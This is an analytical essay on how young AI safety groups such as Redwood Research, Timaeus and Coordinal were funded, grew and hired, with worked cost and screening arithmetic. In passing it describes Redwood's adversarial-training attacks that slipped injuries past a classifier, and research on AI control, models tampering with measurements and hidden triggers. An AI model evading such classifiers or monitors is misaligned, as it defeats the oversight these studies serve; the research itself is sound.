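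Manifund compared its $143,000 in funding for Timaeus to a startup investment. It credited Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million and divided that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus had raised in 2023, which gave a return of 53 times. By that calculation, Manifund's $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regrants. But startups sell new shares each time they raise money, so early investors end up with a smaller fraction. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the next three years, Manifund's stake would be worth about $3.9 million. The calculation also treats the size of a later grant as the value of the research, but grant size mostly reflects how much another funder liked the team.

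Manifund also chose these examples because they worked, and it has not published a comparable account of small grants that led nowhere, such as Coordinal's first $10,000.

Still, in the successes Manifund names, each grant paid for work that would have been useful even if no more money had followed. Long had five weeks of work to do, and Timaeus had a six-month project. Coordinal instead spent its early money on a platform that would need far more money before anyone could use it, and on a demonstration meant to attract that money.

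Coordinal could have set itself a smaller task. The RE-Bench runs cost about $30,000, roughly a quarter of what investors had put in, and Mehta thinks they should have happened 6 to 10 months earlier. The results would then have faced weaker competition, and Coordinal would have had something clear to show funders while it could still pay for the next step. So the size of the grant explains only part of what went wrong. Strong benchmark scores might still not have persuaded Coefficient Giving, whose objection was to the team's experience.

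## Testing a research direction before adding staff

Coordinal ran short of money before it could show that its idea worked. Redwood Research, by contrast, had enough money in 2021 and 2022 to hire for a research direction before its leaders knew whether the direction was any good. By the end of 2023, most of the people it had hired were gone.

### Doubling every six months

In mid-2021 Redwood had six or seven staff. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, it planned to double its technical staff every six months, a goal Shlegeris now calls foolish. The first doubling came on schedule, in January 2022. Six months later Redwood had about 20 people, close to the second doubling, but many were interns or worked part-time. After that the number fell. The table compares the plan with what happened, and its spring 2023 figure comes from Redwood's anonymous critics.

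| Date | Planned technical staff | Actual size |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 | 6 or 7 staff |
| January 2022 | 12 | About 12 |
| Mid-2022 | 24 | About 20, including interns |
| Early 2023 | 48 | About 10 researchers by spring, including people on work trials |
| Late 2023 | | 4 full-time staff |
| Afterwards | | 2 researchers |
| 2025 | | 12 full-time staff |

Under the plan, one more doubling would have taken Redwood Research to 96 technical staff by mid-2023, about as many people as it had estimated were doing alignment work to prevent extreme risks worldwide in 2021. Redwood gave that estimate, very roughly 100, in a public question-and-answer session in October 2021.

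Redwood's leaders hurried because money for AI safety was plentiful, FTX was near its peak, effective altruism was becoming better known, and talented people who wanted to work on the problem kept turning up. Shlegeris thought Redwood could quickly become better than others at managing large amounts of safety research, and he still doesn't think the reasoning was crazy. In 2021, Redwood guessed that another 30 to 100 people would start alignment work if the right institutions existed. It planned to collect project ideas from researchers across the field, hire people to carry them out, and give the new staff managers and operations support.

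This plan assumed that good projects would be available once Redwood had the staff to do them. Redwood knew the assumption might fail. It listed a lack of sufficiently compelling applied research among the likely bottlenecks, because the underlying theory was still immature. When a questioner asked the group to imagine that by 2027 it had spent hundreds of person-years and been useless, one explanation it offered was that its projects had succeeded but turned out not to matter. The person answering called this a big risk.

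According to the same answer, if Redwood failed, it would probably do so before using a hundred researcher-years, so the answer also covered ways the group might waste 30. On the planned schedule, Redwood would have used 30 by about March 2023 and 93 by the end of that year. If a group doubles every six months and takes a year to learn that a direction has failed, it will have quadrupled by then.

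### The injury filter

Redwood's first large project used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails badly, adding them to its training data, and repeating. The group wanted methods that could stop a future AI system from ever taking a rare, disastrous action, and it used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for such an action. Given three sentences of a story, the system had to write a fourth that didn't introduce an injury. A second model, called a classifier, scored each candidate sentence and rejected any that it didn't rate as very likely to be safe. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, using software that showed which words most influenced its score and suggested replacements that might cause an error.

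The target was a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. In its first report, in May 2022, Redwood Research gave these results:

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered sentences that still contained an injury | 0.003% | 0.002%, with wide error bars |
| Time a contractor with the software needed to find a failure | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

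About 2.5% of the unfiltered sentences contained an injury. Before any adversarial training, an ordinary classifier with a strict threshold cut that rate by a factor of roughly 800. It rejected more than half of all candidates with almost no loss of quality, since raters preferred the unfiltered sentences only about 51% of the time. Adversarial training, the purpose of the project, added very little on ordinary stories and doubled the time a determined attacker needed to succeed.

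Redwood presented this as progress. A commenter under the report had hoped for a method that would make failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, and thought this doubling was probably the easiest one to get. A member of the team replied that he had also hoped for more. He blamed the small model, which could not learn much from 4,900 adversarial examples, and said the group had made more progress on attacking than on defending. Later, someone at Redwood needed about 40 minutes with the attack tools to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave the passage a 0.1% chance of describing an injury. Redwood then added a note saying the tone of its first report had been too positive.

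Shlegeris attributes that tone partly to recruiting. Anthropic had recently started and was competing with his organization for some of the same people, so he felt pressure to appear strong and competent. The growth plan therefore seems to have affected how the group interpreted its own evidence, and a group in that position is badly placed to judge whether the evidence justifies more hiring.

In late 2021, months before the first report on the project, Redwood's leaders judged that it had gone well and split the organization between adversarial training and a new direction, interpretability. The group published its more sober reassessment only in September 2022, after its period of fastest hiring. A leading machine learning conference accepted the paper, but when Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, whether it had helped with a later, similar classifier project there, Perez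 said it hadn't had much influence.

Shlegeris now wishes the group had expected to be bad at its first machine learning paper and planned for it. It could have begun with a one-month project that produced something tangible, learned from seeing the whole process through, and then done more small projects. Instead, the group put its entire staff on the first project, added more people for six months, and then continued with four.

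### Interpretability and the December 2022 rethink

Interpretability looked promising in late 2021. Anthropic's researchers had shared unpublished work, and Paul Christiano, who advised Redwood, found the plan reasonable. Shlegeris also thought it suited his strength in inventing mathematical concepts. He now considers this a poor reason to choose it, because that skill turned out not to matter much for the work.

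Redwood produced a well-regarded paper that traced how a small language model performs one simple task, but two other lines of work made its leaders doubt the whole approach. One was causal scrubbing, a method for scoring an explanation of a model's behavior. If an explanation implies that some part of the model's internal activity doesn't matter, researchers replace it with activity from a different input and check whether the behavior persists. When Redwood applied the method to explanations published over the years, the scores were unimpressive.

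The other was a study by Ryan Greenblatt, who had joined around the end of 2021. He tried to explain how very small models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this behavior because it accounted for a relatively large part of the models' errors, whereas most researchers picked behaviors that looked easy to understand. He found many small rules, adjustments to those rules, and adjustments to the adjustments. He saw no simple way to write them down, and no way to reproduce the models' predictions except by training another model. He published almost none of this.

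In December 2022 Redwood was running REMIX, a training program that had brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a short time to apply the group's interpretability methods. During a week's break, Shlegeris became steadily more skeptical that interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He and Greenblatt then went through the problems that interpretability was supposed to solve. For most of them, they could think of an easier approach that didn't require a detailed, human-readable explanation of the model.

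Greenblatt recalled that they had already been much more pessimistic before REMIX began. If so, Redwood brought dozens of people into a research direction its leaders were close to abandoning. The anonymous critics had the impression from conversations that many projects lacked adequate mentorship and failed in predictable ways. They also understood that Redwood did not intend to continue the agenda beyond the next six months, and asked whether the program had been justified. One defense is that trainees take their skills elsewhere. Redwood had designed an earlier bootcamp for about 40 people partly with that in mind, and Shlegeris thinks perhaps a majority of them now work on AI safety. Some REMIX participants may also do so, but a program built around one method gives a narrower education than a general course.

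Both leaders now think Redwood should probably not have done interpretability at all. If it was going to do so anyway, Shlegeris would have started with the simplest experiments that nobody had run, then moved on to harder ones.

### From twenty people to two

Interns and temporary workers left Redwood when their terms ended. Some people left because they were enthusiastic about interpretability and Redwood no longer was, and everyone on adversarial training left because that project was going badly. Shlegeris described many departures as partly the employee's choice and partly his. He would tell someone how they might make the job work, but add that he wasn't very optimistic. A 2023 project on detecting AI systems that tamper with measurements could not use many people well because the difficulty was conceptual, and both sides lost enthusiasm.

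By late 2023 Redwood had four full-time staff, who were writing their first paper on AI control, the attempt to use AI systems safely even if those systems are working against their users. The leaders considered closing Redwood afterwards and joining AI companies to put the ideas into practice. Staff who asked about job security were told they had none. After another departure, only Shlegeris and Greenblatt were still doing research, and Redwood then grew again.

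Shlegeris found it hard to draw general themes from this history, but he suggested that an organization should work out what it wants to do and what it is good at "before hiring a bunch of people." He thinks Redwood's strengths were forecasting how AI development might go and finding modest, practical measures that others would neglect, and that it would have done different work if it had paid more attention to these strengths in 2021. Greenblatt thought the problem was more one of research judgment, such as knowing when to give up and how to build a rough first version.

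Shlegeris and Greenblatt disagreed a little about whether growth could have worked. Redwood had talked seriously with Perez and with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind about joining, and Shlegeris thought either would have made the larger staff far more productive. Greenblatt replied that Perez knew less in 2022 than he does now, and would have needed strong opinions on the right questions to change Redwood's course. Greenblatt also wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now does too little ambitious research.

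### What outsiders thought Redwood could have known

The anonymous critics thought the outcome of Redwood's adversarial training project had been predictable. Hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against deliberately misleading inputs, mostly images, with little success. On a standard image test, the best defended model was right less than half the time when an attacker made barely perceptible changes to each picture. Redwood let its attackers change text however they liked, which is harder to defend against. The critics thought a proper literature review and conversations with specialists would have saved a lot of time and money. They estimated that Redwood had spent as much as 25–30% of its budget on expanding projects before it had an agenda it was confident in, and that it could have produced the same research for $4 million to $8 million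 over two years. They also thought Redwood lacked an experienced researcher, and estimated that one would cost $200,000 to $300,000 a year.

Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood on part of this work, accepted some of this. After the paper, the group had tried several simpler tasks and stopped after some months without enough progress. Steinhardt thought it should have stopped within one or two months. Part of the delay came from the group not knowing earlier research well, and it spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem. He also thought the project had taken on two ambitious goals at once. It allowed attackers unlimited freedom, which Redwood cared about, and it used a definition of failure that only people could judge, which Redwood mostly didn't care about.

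But he rejected the idea that the literature should have put Redwood off. He said most machine learning researchers would have called the problem infeasible, and he wouldn't have treated that as a reason to avoid it. Another commenter argued that image research was the wrong comparison and that work at Meta and elsewhere on finding misleading examples for language models was closer. Someone else agreed that this work was relevant but strongly disagreed that Redwood had merely duplicated it.

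The critics reported that Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, had come to see the fast scaling as a mistake, and that two people at Coefficient Giving had raised the subject with Redwood. It isn't clear when they raised it or whether they gave reasons Redwood could have checked.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Steinhardt is right that past failures shouldn't be enough to stop six people from trying a research direction. But those failures are a strong reason not to double the staff until the new attempt has done something the old ones didn't. A literature review would probably have helped Redwood most by lowering its estimate of its chances of success.

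### When hiring early pays

Suppose a group of six is considering hiring 12 more people for a research direction that it will be able to judge in six months. If it hires now, the new staff will work six person-years before then. Let *p* be the probability that the direction holds up, and *v* the value of each person-year if it does, as a multiple of its cost. Suppose also that the work is worth nothing if the direction fails. Each dollar spent early then returns *p* × *v* dollars of value on average, so hiring early is worthwhile only when *p* × *v* exceeds 1. At *p* = 0.3, *v* must exceed about 3.3.

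At $200,000 per person-year for salaries and overheads, the six person-years cost $1.2 million. If *v* is 5, they are worth $6 million when the research direction holds up and $1.8 million on average, so hiring early seems worthwhile.

The group could instead wait and keep the money. Suppose that if the direction holds, it hires the same 12 people six months later, and the delay makes their work worth 10% less. If the direction fails, it spends the $1.2 million on something else worth the same amount.

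| | Direction holds (30%) | Direction fails (70%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire now | $6 million | $0 | $1.8 million |
| Wait six months | $5.4 million | $1.2 million | $2.46 million |

Waiting is better here, even though *p* × *v* is 1.5. Passing the simple test is necessary but not enough to justify hiring now. In this example, hiring now would be better only if a six-month delay destroyed almost half the value of the work. Some founders who expect dangerous AI very soon may believe this, but they should say so, because the decision depends on it.

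The calculation leaves out factors on both sides, including some that favor hiring early. People who work on a failed direction learn things and may do good work elsewhere. In 2021, Redwood counted this as part of its value, including the possibility that other organizations would hire its employees away. If each person-year on a failed direction still returned 40% of its cost, *v* would have to exceed only 2.4 at *p* = 0.3. Good candidates may also take other jobs while a direction is being tested, which mattered to a group competing with Anthropic.

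New staff take up the time of the people who are supposed to be testing the direction. Dismissing them later means paying severance and losing goodwill, and some will stop trusting small organizations. A larger staff can also bias the organization's judgment of the results, because it is much harder to conclude that a method has failed when 12 people's jobs depend on it. A six-month test may easily become a year-long one.

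### A staged test

The group can learn most of what it needs to know before it hires anyone. The table shows one way it could do this, again assuming $200,000 per person-year.

| Stage | Who and how long | Cost | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small project | Two people, one month | $33,000 | They finish something that others can read or use |
| Simple baseline | Two people, one month | $33,000 | The obvious method leaves a gap worth closing |
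| New method | Three people, two months | $100,000 | It beats the baseline on a measure that the group chose beforehand |
| Outside review | Three specialists, a few days each, within a month | $10,000 in fees | They expect the result to hold on harder cases |

The test takes five months and costs about $177,000, or 15% of the $1.2 million. If the group hasn't met all the conditions by the end of the fifth month, it drops the direction or writes a new plan with a new stopping date.

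Redwood's later experience supports starting with very few people. The first paper on AI control took about four months, with an average of two or three people working on it. Greenblatt attributed the speed partly to a few people owning the whole project and waiting less for one another. A follow-up paper took 16 or 17 months. People kept joining and leaving, several of them inexperienced, and the group put a lot of work into experiments before it had a good setting for them. The follow-up also had few people for much of that time, so a small team isn't sufficient. Shlegeris thought luck had also helped the first paper, because a suitable set of programming problems already existed.

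A baseline is the result of an ordinary method, which a new method has to beat. In 2021 Redwood defended its adversarial training project as a baseline for more advanced techniques, and warned that researchers often claim to beat an existing method that would do just as well if they used it properly. Yet in a later project on detecting hidden triggers while a model runs, the group began with sophisticated methods and was slow to discover that simple ones did better. In the injury project, the strict threshold accounted for most of the gain, and a founder who had seen that figure in the second month would have had good reason to ask what adversarial training would add.

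Founders want their direction to succeed, so they tend to judge it generously. Suppose again that 30% of directions are good, and that a careful outside review passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A direction that passes has a 56% chance of being good, and hiring requires a *v* of only 1.8. If the founders review their own work and pass 70% of the bad directions, that chance is only 36%, and *v* must exceed 2.8. The founders have then learned almost nothing from five months of work. Redwood passed its own work in this way in late 2021, when it judged that its first project had gone well.

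The reviewers should include someone who knows the older literature and someone who doubts the approach. They also need to see the failures. Such a review can be quick: the commenter under Redwood's first report found its main weakness by reading only the report and the paper behind it. That criticism would have been more useful before the hiring.

Steinhardt's one or two months is a useful time limit for testing a single approach, and it is shorter than most researchers would choose. Setting the stopping date in advance also protects staff, who can see the decision coming. If the result is promising but unclear, the group can extend the test once, with the same small team.

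A group that passes the test shouldn't hire all 12 people at once. It could hire three, wait until they are producing results, and then hire the rest. Before each round of hiring, it should be able to name the project each new person will work on, because in 2023 the main problem for some people at Redwood was a lack of well-defined work.

A staged test can still miss problems. It would probably have stopped or shrunk Redwood's adversarial training project, which had a clear measure of success from the start. Interpretability is a harder case. The published results looked good in late 2021, and Greenblatt later felt that the literature had led the group to overestimate how much researchers understood. A five-month test would have produced similar-looking results, and specialists who shared the field's optimism might have passed them. Redwood also had to invent a way to score explanations.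 Founders should keep the team small until someone can tell good results from bad ones.

### Groups that grew without reversing

Redwood's critics compared it with a larger group, Sergey Levine's robotics and machine learning lab at Berkeley, which had two postdoctoral researchers, 22 graduate students and 29 part-time undergraduates. By their count, the lab published five papers as good as Redwood's in 2022, and about 25 weaker ones, on a substantially smaller budget. Its subject was less relevant to alignment, and an established professor ran it, but it shows that a large, mostly junior group can be productive if it spreads its people over many projects that can fail independently. Redwood put most of its staff on two research directions, and most of the jobs were lost when these failed.

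Timaeus received its largest grants only in 2025, when funders could look at more than a year of its work. Before then, it could hardly have afforded to double its staff every six months. Redwood, by contrast, started with $10 million. The anonymous critics argued that young organizations should generally get smaller grants until they have a track record and expand after that, and Timaeus is a reasonable example of how that can work. Small grants can make founders expand in stages when they wouldn't do so on their own, though Coordinal's experience shows that they can also leave a founder with too little money to finish a test.

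Groups that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, can check their research direction with a handful of staff by seeing whether developers let them examine models and act on what they find. An interpretability group may wait years for an equally clear signal. So if testing groups have grown more smoothly, the type of work may explain it as well as their founders' caution does.

The most direct comparison is with Redwood itself, since Shlegeris helped lead it through both periods of growth. The second time, the group had a finished paper and a clearer idea of its strengths before it hired, and it grew from two researchers to a staff of 12. Shlegeris and Greenblatt planned only some further growth over the next six months, and they treated their larger number of interns and trainees partly as an experiment. They had also become better researchers by then, and the field had many more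 experienced people to hire, so the order of hiring can't fully explain why the second period went better.

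## Hiring through networks, credentials and work trials

Once a research direction has passed its test, the group needs more people to work on it. In a first hiring round, founders define the job, look for candidates, screen applications, test the people who remain, perhaps give a few of them work trials, and then choose. Mistakes in the early steps often surface only at the end, when the group likes someone it has no clear role for.

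### Defining the job

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, said it grew too fast partly because it did not have a very clear idea of the research it wanted to produce. He had worried that waiting for one would slow the group's learning and keep people out of the field, but he later decided he had been wrong.

A draft advertisement usually shows whether a job is too vague. If it lists qualities such as "brilliant" and "mission-driven", but the founders can't name the person's tasks for the first three months, they aren't ready to hire. A group in a hurry, as the Center for AI Policy was, may be tempted to put this off. METR's *Research Assistant*, a job advertisement that closed in January 2024, is a good example of a specific job. The new employee would read records of AI agents attempting complex tasks, note their mistakes, build new tasks and improve the software around the agents, for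 $108,000 a year.

The founders can also use a list of tasks to test candidates. At this stage they should decide whether the new person will carry out a plan or help choose one, because helping to choose a plan takes much more experience, which few people in the field have.

### Why founders recruit people they know

Young AI safety organizations find many of their candidates among effective altruists, rationalists and graduates of fellowships such as MATS, mainly because it is faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger from the internet. A MATS mentor has also seen how a fellow does research, which a founder can't learn from a CV.

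Shared aims matter too, particularly when a group can't match company salaries. The anonymous critics estimated that Redwood paid junior and mid-level research engineers $150,000 to $250,000 a year, while companies paid comparable engineers $200,000 to $500,000. Candidates who accept the lower salary probably care about the work, so founders spend less time explaining why it matters.

Larger organizations with formal hiring processes also use networks. The nonprofit METR advertised for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, a job paying $250,000 to $450,000, and offered $21,000 to anyone who referred the successful candidate. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that METR had hired former employees of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and the donor adviser Longview.

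One drawback of hiring through networks is a narrow set of skills. Some researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle text, complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods. Dan H, who had started a doctorate at Berkeley, wrote in reply to the Redwood critique that the Bay Area's effective altruist community had too much ego for its skill and tended to analyze deep learning from the armchair. A group that recruits only from this community may not notice which skills all its members lack.

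People who hire through their networks also end up judging their friends. According to Transformer, it is hard to imagine a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Rejecting a friend, or later having to dismiss one, is personally hard for a founder. An early sign of this problem is a shortlist made up entirely of people a founder already knows. Another is an interviewer who vouches warmly for a candidate but can't describe anything the candidate has made.

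Several people who commented under Transformer's article agreed with it, but one thought that most of its criticism was a few years out of date. This reader said that most programs now try to bring in outsiders, citing BlueDot Impact's paid advertisements on LinkedIn, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. The reader may well be right about training programs, which recruit hundreds of people, but this doesn't show that a three-person startup looks further for hires than it used to.

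People in the community also disagree about how much shared aims should count in hiring. Someone who had run a small AI safety group argued on the EA Forum that an accountant who doesn't care about the mission may be fine, but that a small organization would have to limit how far such a person could rise. Others replied that many people outside effective altruism understand and care about an organization's mission. Both points seem right. Founders can ask every candidate what the organization is trying to do and where its plan might fail, and judge the answers instead of the candidate's social circle.

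### The dispute over Redwood's senior staff

The anonymous critics said that Redwood recruited almost exclusively from the effective altruism community and had few senior machine learning researchers. At its largest it had 15 researchers, including people on work trials but not interns. The one with the most machine learning experience had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered equivalent to a new PhD, typically the minimum for a research scientist at a major AI company. They blamed the shortage of senior researchers for at least two disruptive changes of research direction, each followed by several job losses.

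The critics credited Redwood's leaders with experience in alignment, and conceded that only a handful of people were senior in both alignment and machine learning. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt advised Redwood, but only part-time. The critics also said Redwood had dismissed some of its more experienced machine learning staff. When a reader asked whether these people had quit, the critics answered that, to their knowledge, Redwood had let them go.

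Much of the response was about what counts as senior. One commenter argued that modern machine learning is so new that many of its research scientists didn't start out with a doctorate in it. Another said that Buck Shlegeris's LinkedIn profile showed more than ten years of software engineering, while the critics had counted three. The critics replied that they had counted only substantial engineering jobs and that their complaint was about machine learning in any case.

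Steinhardt, who had worked with Shlegeris, rated him above most people with doctorates in machine learning and equal to a research scientist at a top university. He thought Shlegeris was weaker than this group at running experiments but very strong conceptually. Some of the critics then raised their opinion of him. Thomas replied that Redwood had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before its first project, and that rapid growth had strained leaders who had little management experience. He did not address the question of senior researchers, which surprised at least one reader.

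Steinhardt's defense supports part of the criticism. He expected Shlegeris to do best when paired with a good experimental researcher, or after gaining more experience himself, and a senior hire could have provided that experience in 2021. A doctorate would have been a poor test for that hire. A better one would have been whether the candidate had taken a similar project from idea to finished result and had ever stopped one early for good reasons.

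Founders can tell they lack experienced researchers when nobody on staff can say whether a result is surprising, so every technical argument has to wait for a part-time adviser. Finding such a researcher is harder. The critics recommended that Redwood publish more for the wider machine learning community, partly so that experienced people there would hear of it. By spring 2023, conferences had accepted two of Redwood's papers. The critics had similar worries about Conjecture, which they thought had grown too fast for its few experienced people to mentor the rest.

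### Screening applications

Suppose a group gets 100 applications for a job, and 10 of the applicants could do it well. The founders read every application and pass 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the unsuitable ones. They then give everyone who is left a short test that is just as accurate as the first screen and independent of it.

| Stage | Suitable | Unsuitable | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
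| All applicants | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After the first screen | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| After the second screen | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |

The first screen is right about four people in five, but most of the 26 people it passes are unsuitable because far more unsuitable people applied. A founder who hired straight from this group would probably choose badly. The second screen reduces the group to ten, but by then the two screens have rejected 3.6 of the 10 suitable applicants.

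The second screen helps this much only if it draws on new information. Suppose the first reader favors applicants from a well-known fellowship, and the second asks a friend at the same fellowship for an opinion. If the second opinion always matches the first, 26 people remain, of whom 8 are suitable, and the founders will feel more confident without having learned anything.

The same arithmetic explains why networks are attractive. Say friends recommend 20 people, of whom 6 are suitable. One screen leaves 7.6 people, 63% of them suitable, which is almost as high a share as after two screens of the open pool, and it is much faster. But it leaves 4.8 suitable people instead of 6.4. The true starting share may also be lower than 30% if the friends and the founders overrate the same kind of person.

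Founders can check their first-stage screening by testing five randomly chosen applicants from the 74 they rejected. If the screen works as assumed, only 2 of the 74 are suitable, and the founders will find at least one of them about 13% of the time. If two of the five turn out to be suitable, the founders should reread the rejected applications.

MATS has a much larger version of this problem. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to its analysis of its own selection process (MATS, 2026). A language model screened out clear misfits, software scored the rest against written criteria, and about 600 people went on to the research groups they had chosen. Mentors then ranked them, and about 120 received offers.

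MATS compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the same people. It concluded in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* that it could at best identify the people unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth was "largely guesswork". A small group should probably use its first screen to remove people who clearly can't do the job, rather than spend hours arguing over whether an application is third or eighth best.

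### What a doctorate, papers or a fellowship predict

Credentials are quick to read, so founders lean on them most when they have many applications and little time. There is little evidence that they predict good research. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American programs that train doctors as researchers, using records of 4,659 alumni nationally and 593 graduates of two medical schools. Measures such as grades and admission test scores, alone or together, didn't predict how well students did in the program or how much research they did afterwards. At the two schools, publications during the doctorate also didn't predict whether graduates ended up in a research workplace.

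These students had all won places in a selective program, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. Height hardly predicts scoring among professional basketball players, but it would predict a lot in a team chosen at random. Statisticians call this range restriction. It also affects the MATS comparison, which included none of the people MATS turned down and only 55 to 67 fellows in each of three cohorts.

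Some signals seem to influence selection more than they should. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in one cohort, a standard coding test helped applicants get in but didn't track the research engineering they did once there. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that references from AI safety organizations were the strongest signal of whether a mentor would rank an applicant, but it treats performance as a separate question. The referee may know something useful about the applicant, or the mentor may trust people in the same circle.

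A fellowship's meaning as a credential can also change over time. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* puts the acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Recent fellows therefore faced much stiffer competition, though early fellows have had three more years to produce work that a founder can read.

When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, the benefit they named most often was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference got 30, 24 and 21, or 75 together. Answering was optional, so successful alumni are probably overrepresented. Even so, the fellowship seems to work as a credential and a network at least as much as a course. It doesn't guarantee a job. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that of 36 people in a 2024 extension program, 6% were at technical safety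 organizations by that December and 17% had found no work. Founders can often find fellows who are available to hire.

Funders also rely on networks and credentials. Redwood got its first large grant with almost no track record, but it had strong endorsements from Christiano, who had proposed one of its first projects, and from an employee of the funder. Coordinal's Ronak Mehta had finished MATS, but Coefficient Giving still turned the project down for lack of research experience. A founder may therefore have a sensible reason to hire someone with a doctorate and a list of papers, even if a less credentialed candidate would do the job as well. It is better to be open about this reason, because someone hired to reassure funders may expect to lead the research.

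### Tests and interviews

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well hiring methods predict job performance. They report the result as a correlation, from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). For years most people relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered most of its figures.

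The last column of the table converts the newer correlations into the chance that, of two random applicants, the higher scorer would also do the job better, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Method | 1998 correlation | 2022 correlation | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
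| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against a standard set beforehand. A work sample test asks candidates to do part of the job, such as finding the fault in an experiment. An unstructured interview is a conversation, and on these figures it predicts job performance only a little better than chance.

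The dispute over the new figures is about range restriction. Employers see the job performance only of people they hired, which makes a test's correlation with performance look weaker than it is, so researchers adjust it upward. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that earlier adjustments were far too large. About 80% of the studies had tested current employees, whom the employer had usually chosen by some other method, so the test itself had done little to narrow the range of scores.

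In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) objected that this reasoning was mainly conceptual and that such an important challenge needs empirical evidence. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) also disputed it in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, citing conditions in which the range among current employees could be quite narrow. Sackett's team agreed that such conditions exist but thought them uncommon. In *A reply to commentaries*, they described their averages as a road map to the more promising methods, not as a forecast for any one employer.

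Structured interviews beat unstructured ones by a wide margin in both columns, and the biggest changes are in cognitive tests and work samples, so founders don't need to settle this argument. The spread around each average matters more to them. The correlation for structured interviews mostly ranged from 0.18 to 0.66 across studies, so a badly designed one may be no better than a chat. Hough and Oswald (2023) point out in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that an interview is only a method, and what it measures depends on the questions.

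The research covers many kinds of work and mostly judges performance by supervisors' ratings, so applying it to a six-person research group is partly guesswork. Sackett and colleagues also warn that work samples and job knowledge tests don't suit beginners who will learn on the job. A founder might instead give a junior candidate a short paper and some unfamiliar code and watch how the person learns.

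Busy founders can easily make the mistake of skipping the scoring. The early sign is an interviewer who remembers a great conversation but took no notes. Interviewers should score their notes separately before they talk, or the first person to speak will tend to decide for everyone. Where possible, whoever grades a written test shouldn't know who wrote it, which also helps when a friend has applied.

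Candidates can now use AI systems to do many take-home tests. About 394 applicants took a test of research judgment for MATS's 2026 cohort, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* has a separate category, "Cheated", for people who misused AI tools. Since most research engineers will use such tools at work, a small group can allow them in the test and then ask candidates to explain and change their answers on a live call.

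### Work trials and the final decision

Work trials come closest to the real job, which is why young organizations like them, but they also require the most from candidates. Critics of Redwood Research reported that its trials had sometimes lasted several months, while similar organizations usually kept them to weeks. The longest trial they knew of lasted four months. They also reported that several people had found the uncertainty stressful. They accepted that a trial is one of the more reliable ways to judge fit, but asked Redwood to set a standard length and decide sooner.

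METR's published descriptions of its hiring process show that its work trials have become shorter. Candidates for an earlier research assistant job did one to three tests, the first often taking less than an hour, and METR paid for any test it expected to take two hours or more. The last stage was usually a trial of a few weeks, which METR was willing to adapt to each candidate. METR's current *Careers* page, which covers all jobs, describes an in-person trial that typically lasts about two days. METR pays for tests and trials and covers travel, "subject to visa and other restrictions". It doesn't explain why trials became shorter, but the earlier job was remote, which may account for some of the difference.

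An organization should treat a trial as paid work. In the United States and Britain, it generally owes at least the minimum wage to anyone who does useful work under its direction, whatever it calls the arrangement. A trial of several months with regular hours looks much like a job, so treating the person as a contractor risks misclassifying an employee. The two sides also need a signed agreement on pay, dates, confidentiality and who owns the work.

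Some people can't accept a trial. Foreign candidates may be allowed to visit for an interview but not to do paid work, and someone on an American H-1B visa can generally work only for the employer that sponsored it. Others have children to look after, have contracts that forbid outside work, or would lose their health insurance if they quit. Experienced people with good jobs are the least likely to leave them for a trial that may not lead to a job. Long trials therefore favor students, recent fellows and the unemployed, and an organization that relies on them will find it harder to hire the senior staff it lacks.

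Suppose the ten people left after the two screens are offered either a short trial or a long one, for a job that pays $150,000 a year. The short trial lasts two days and is as accurate as the earlier screens. The long one lasts four months and passes 90% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable ones, but half of each group can't take it.

| Trial | Suitable people who pass | Unsuitable people who pass | Share suitable | Pay for everyone on trial |
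|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 5.1 | 0.7 | 88% | About $11,500 |
| Four months | 2.9 | 0.2 | 94% | $250,000 |

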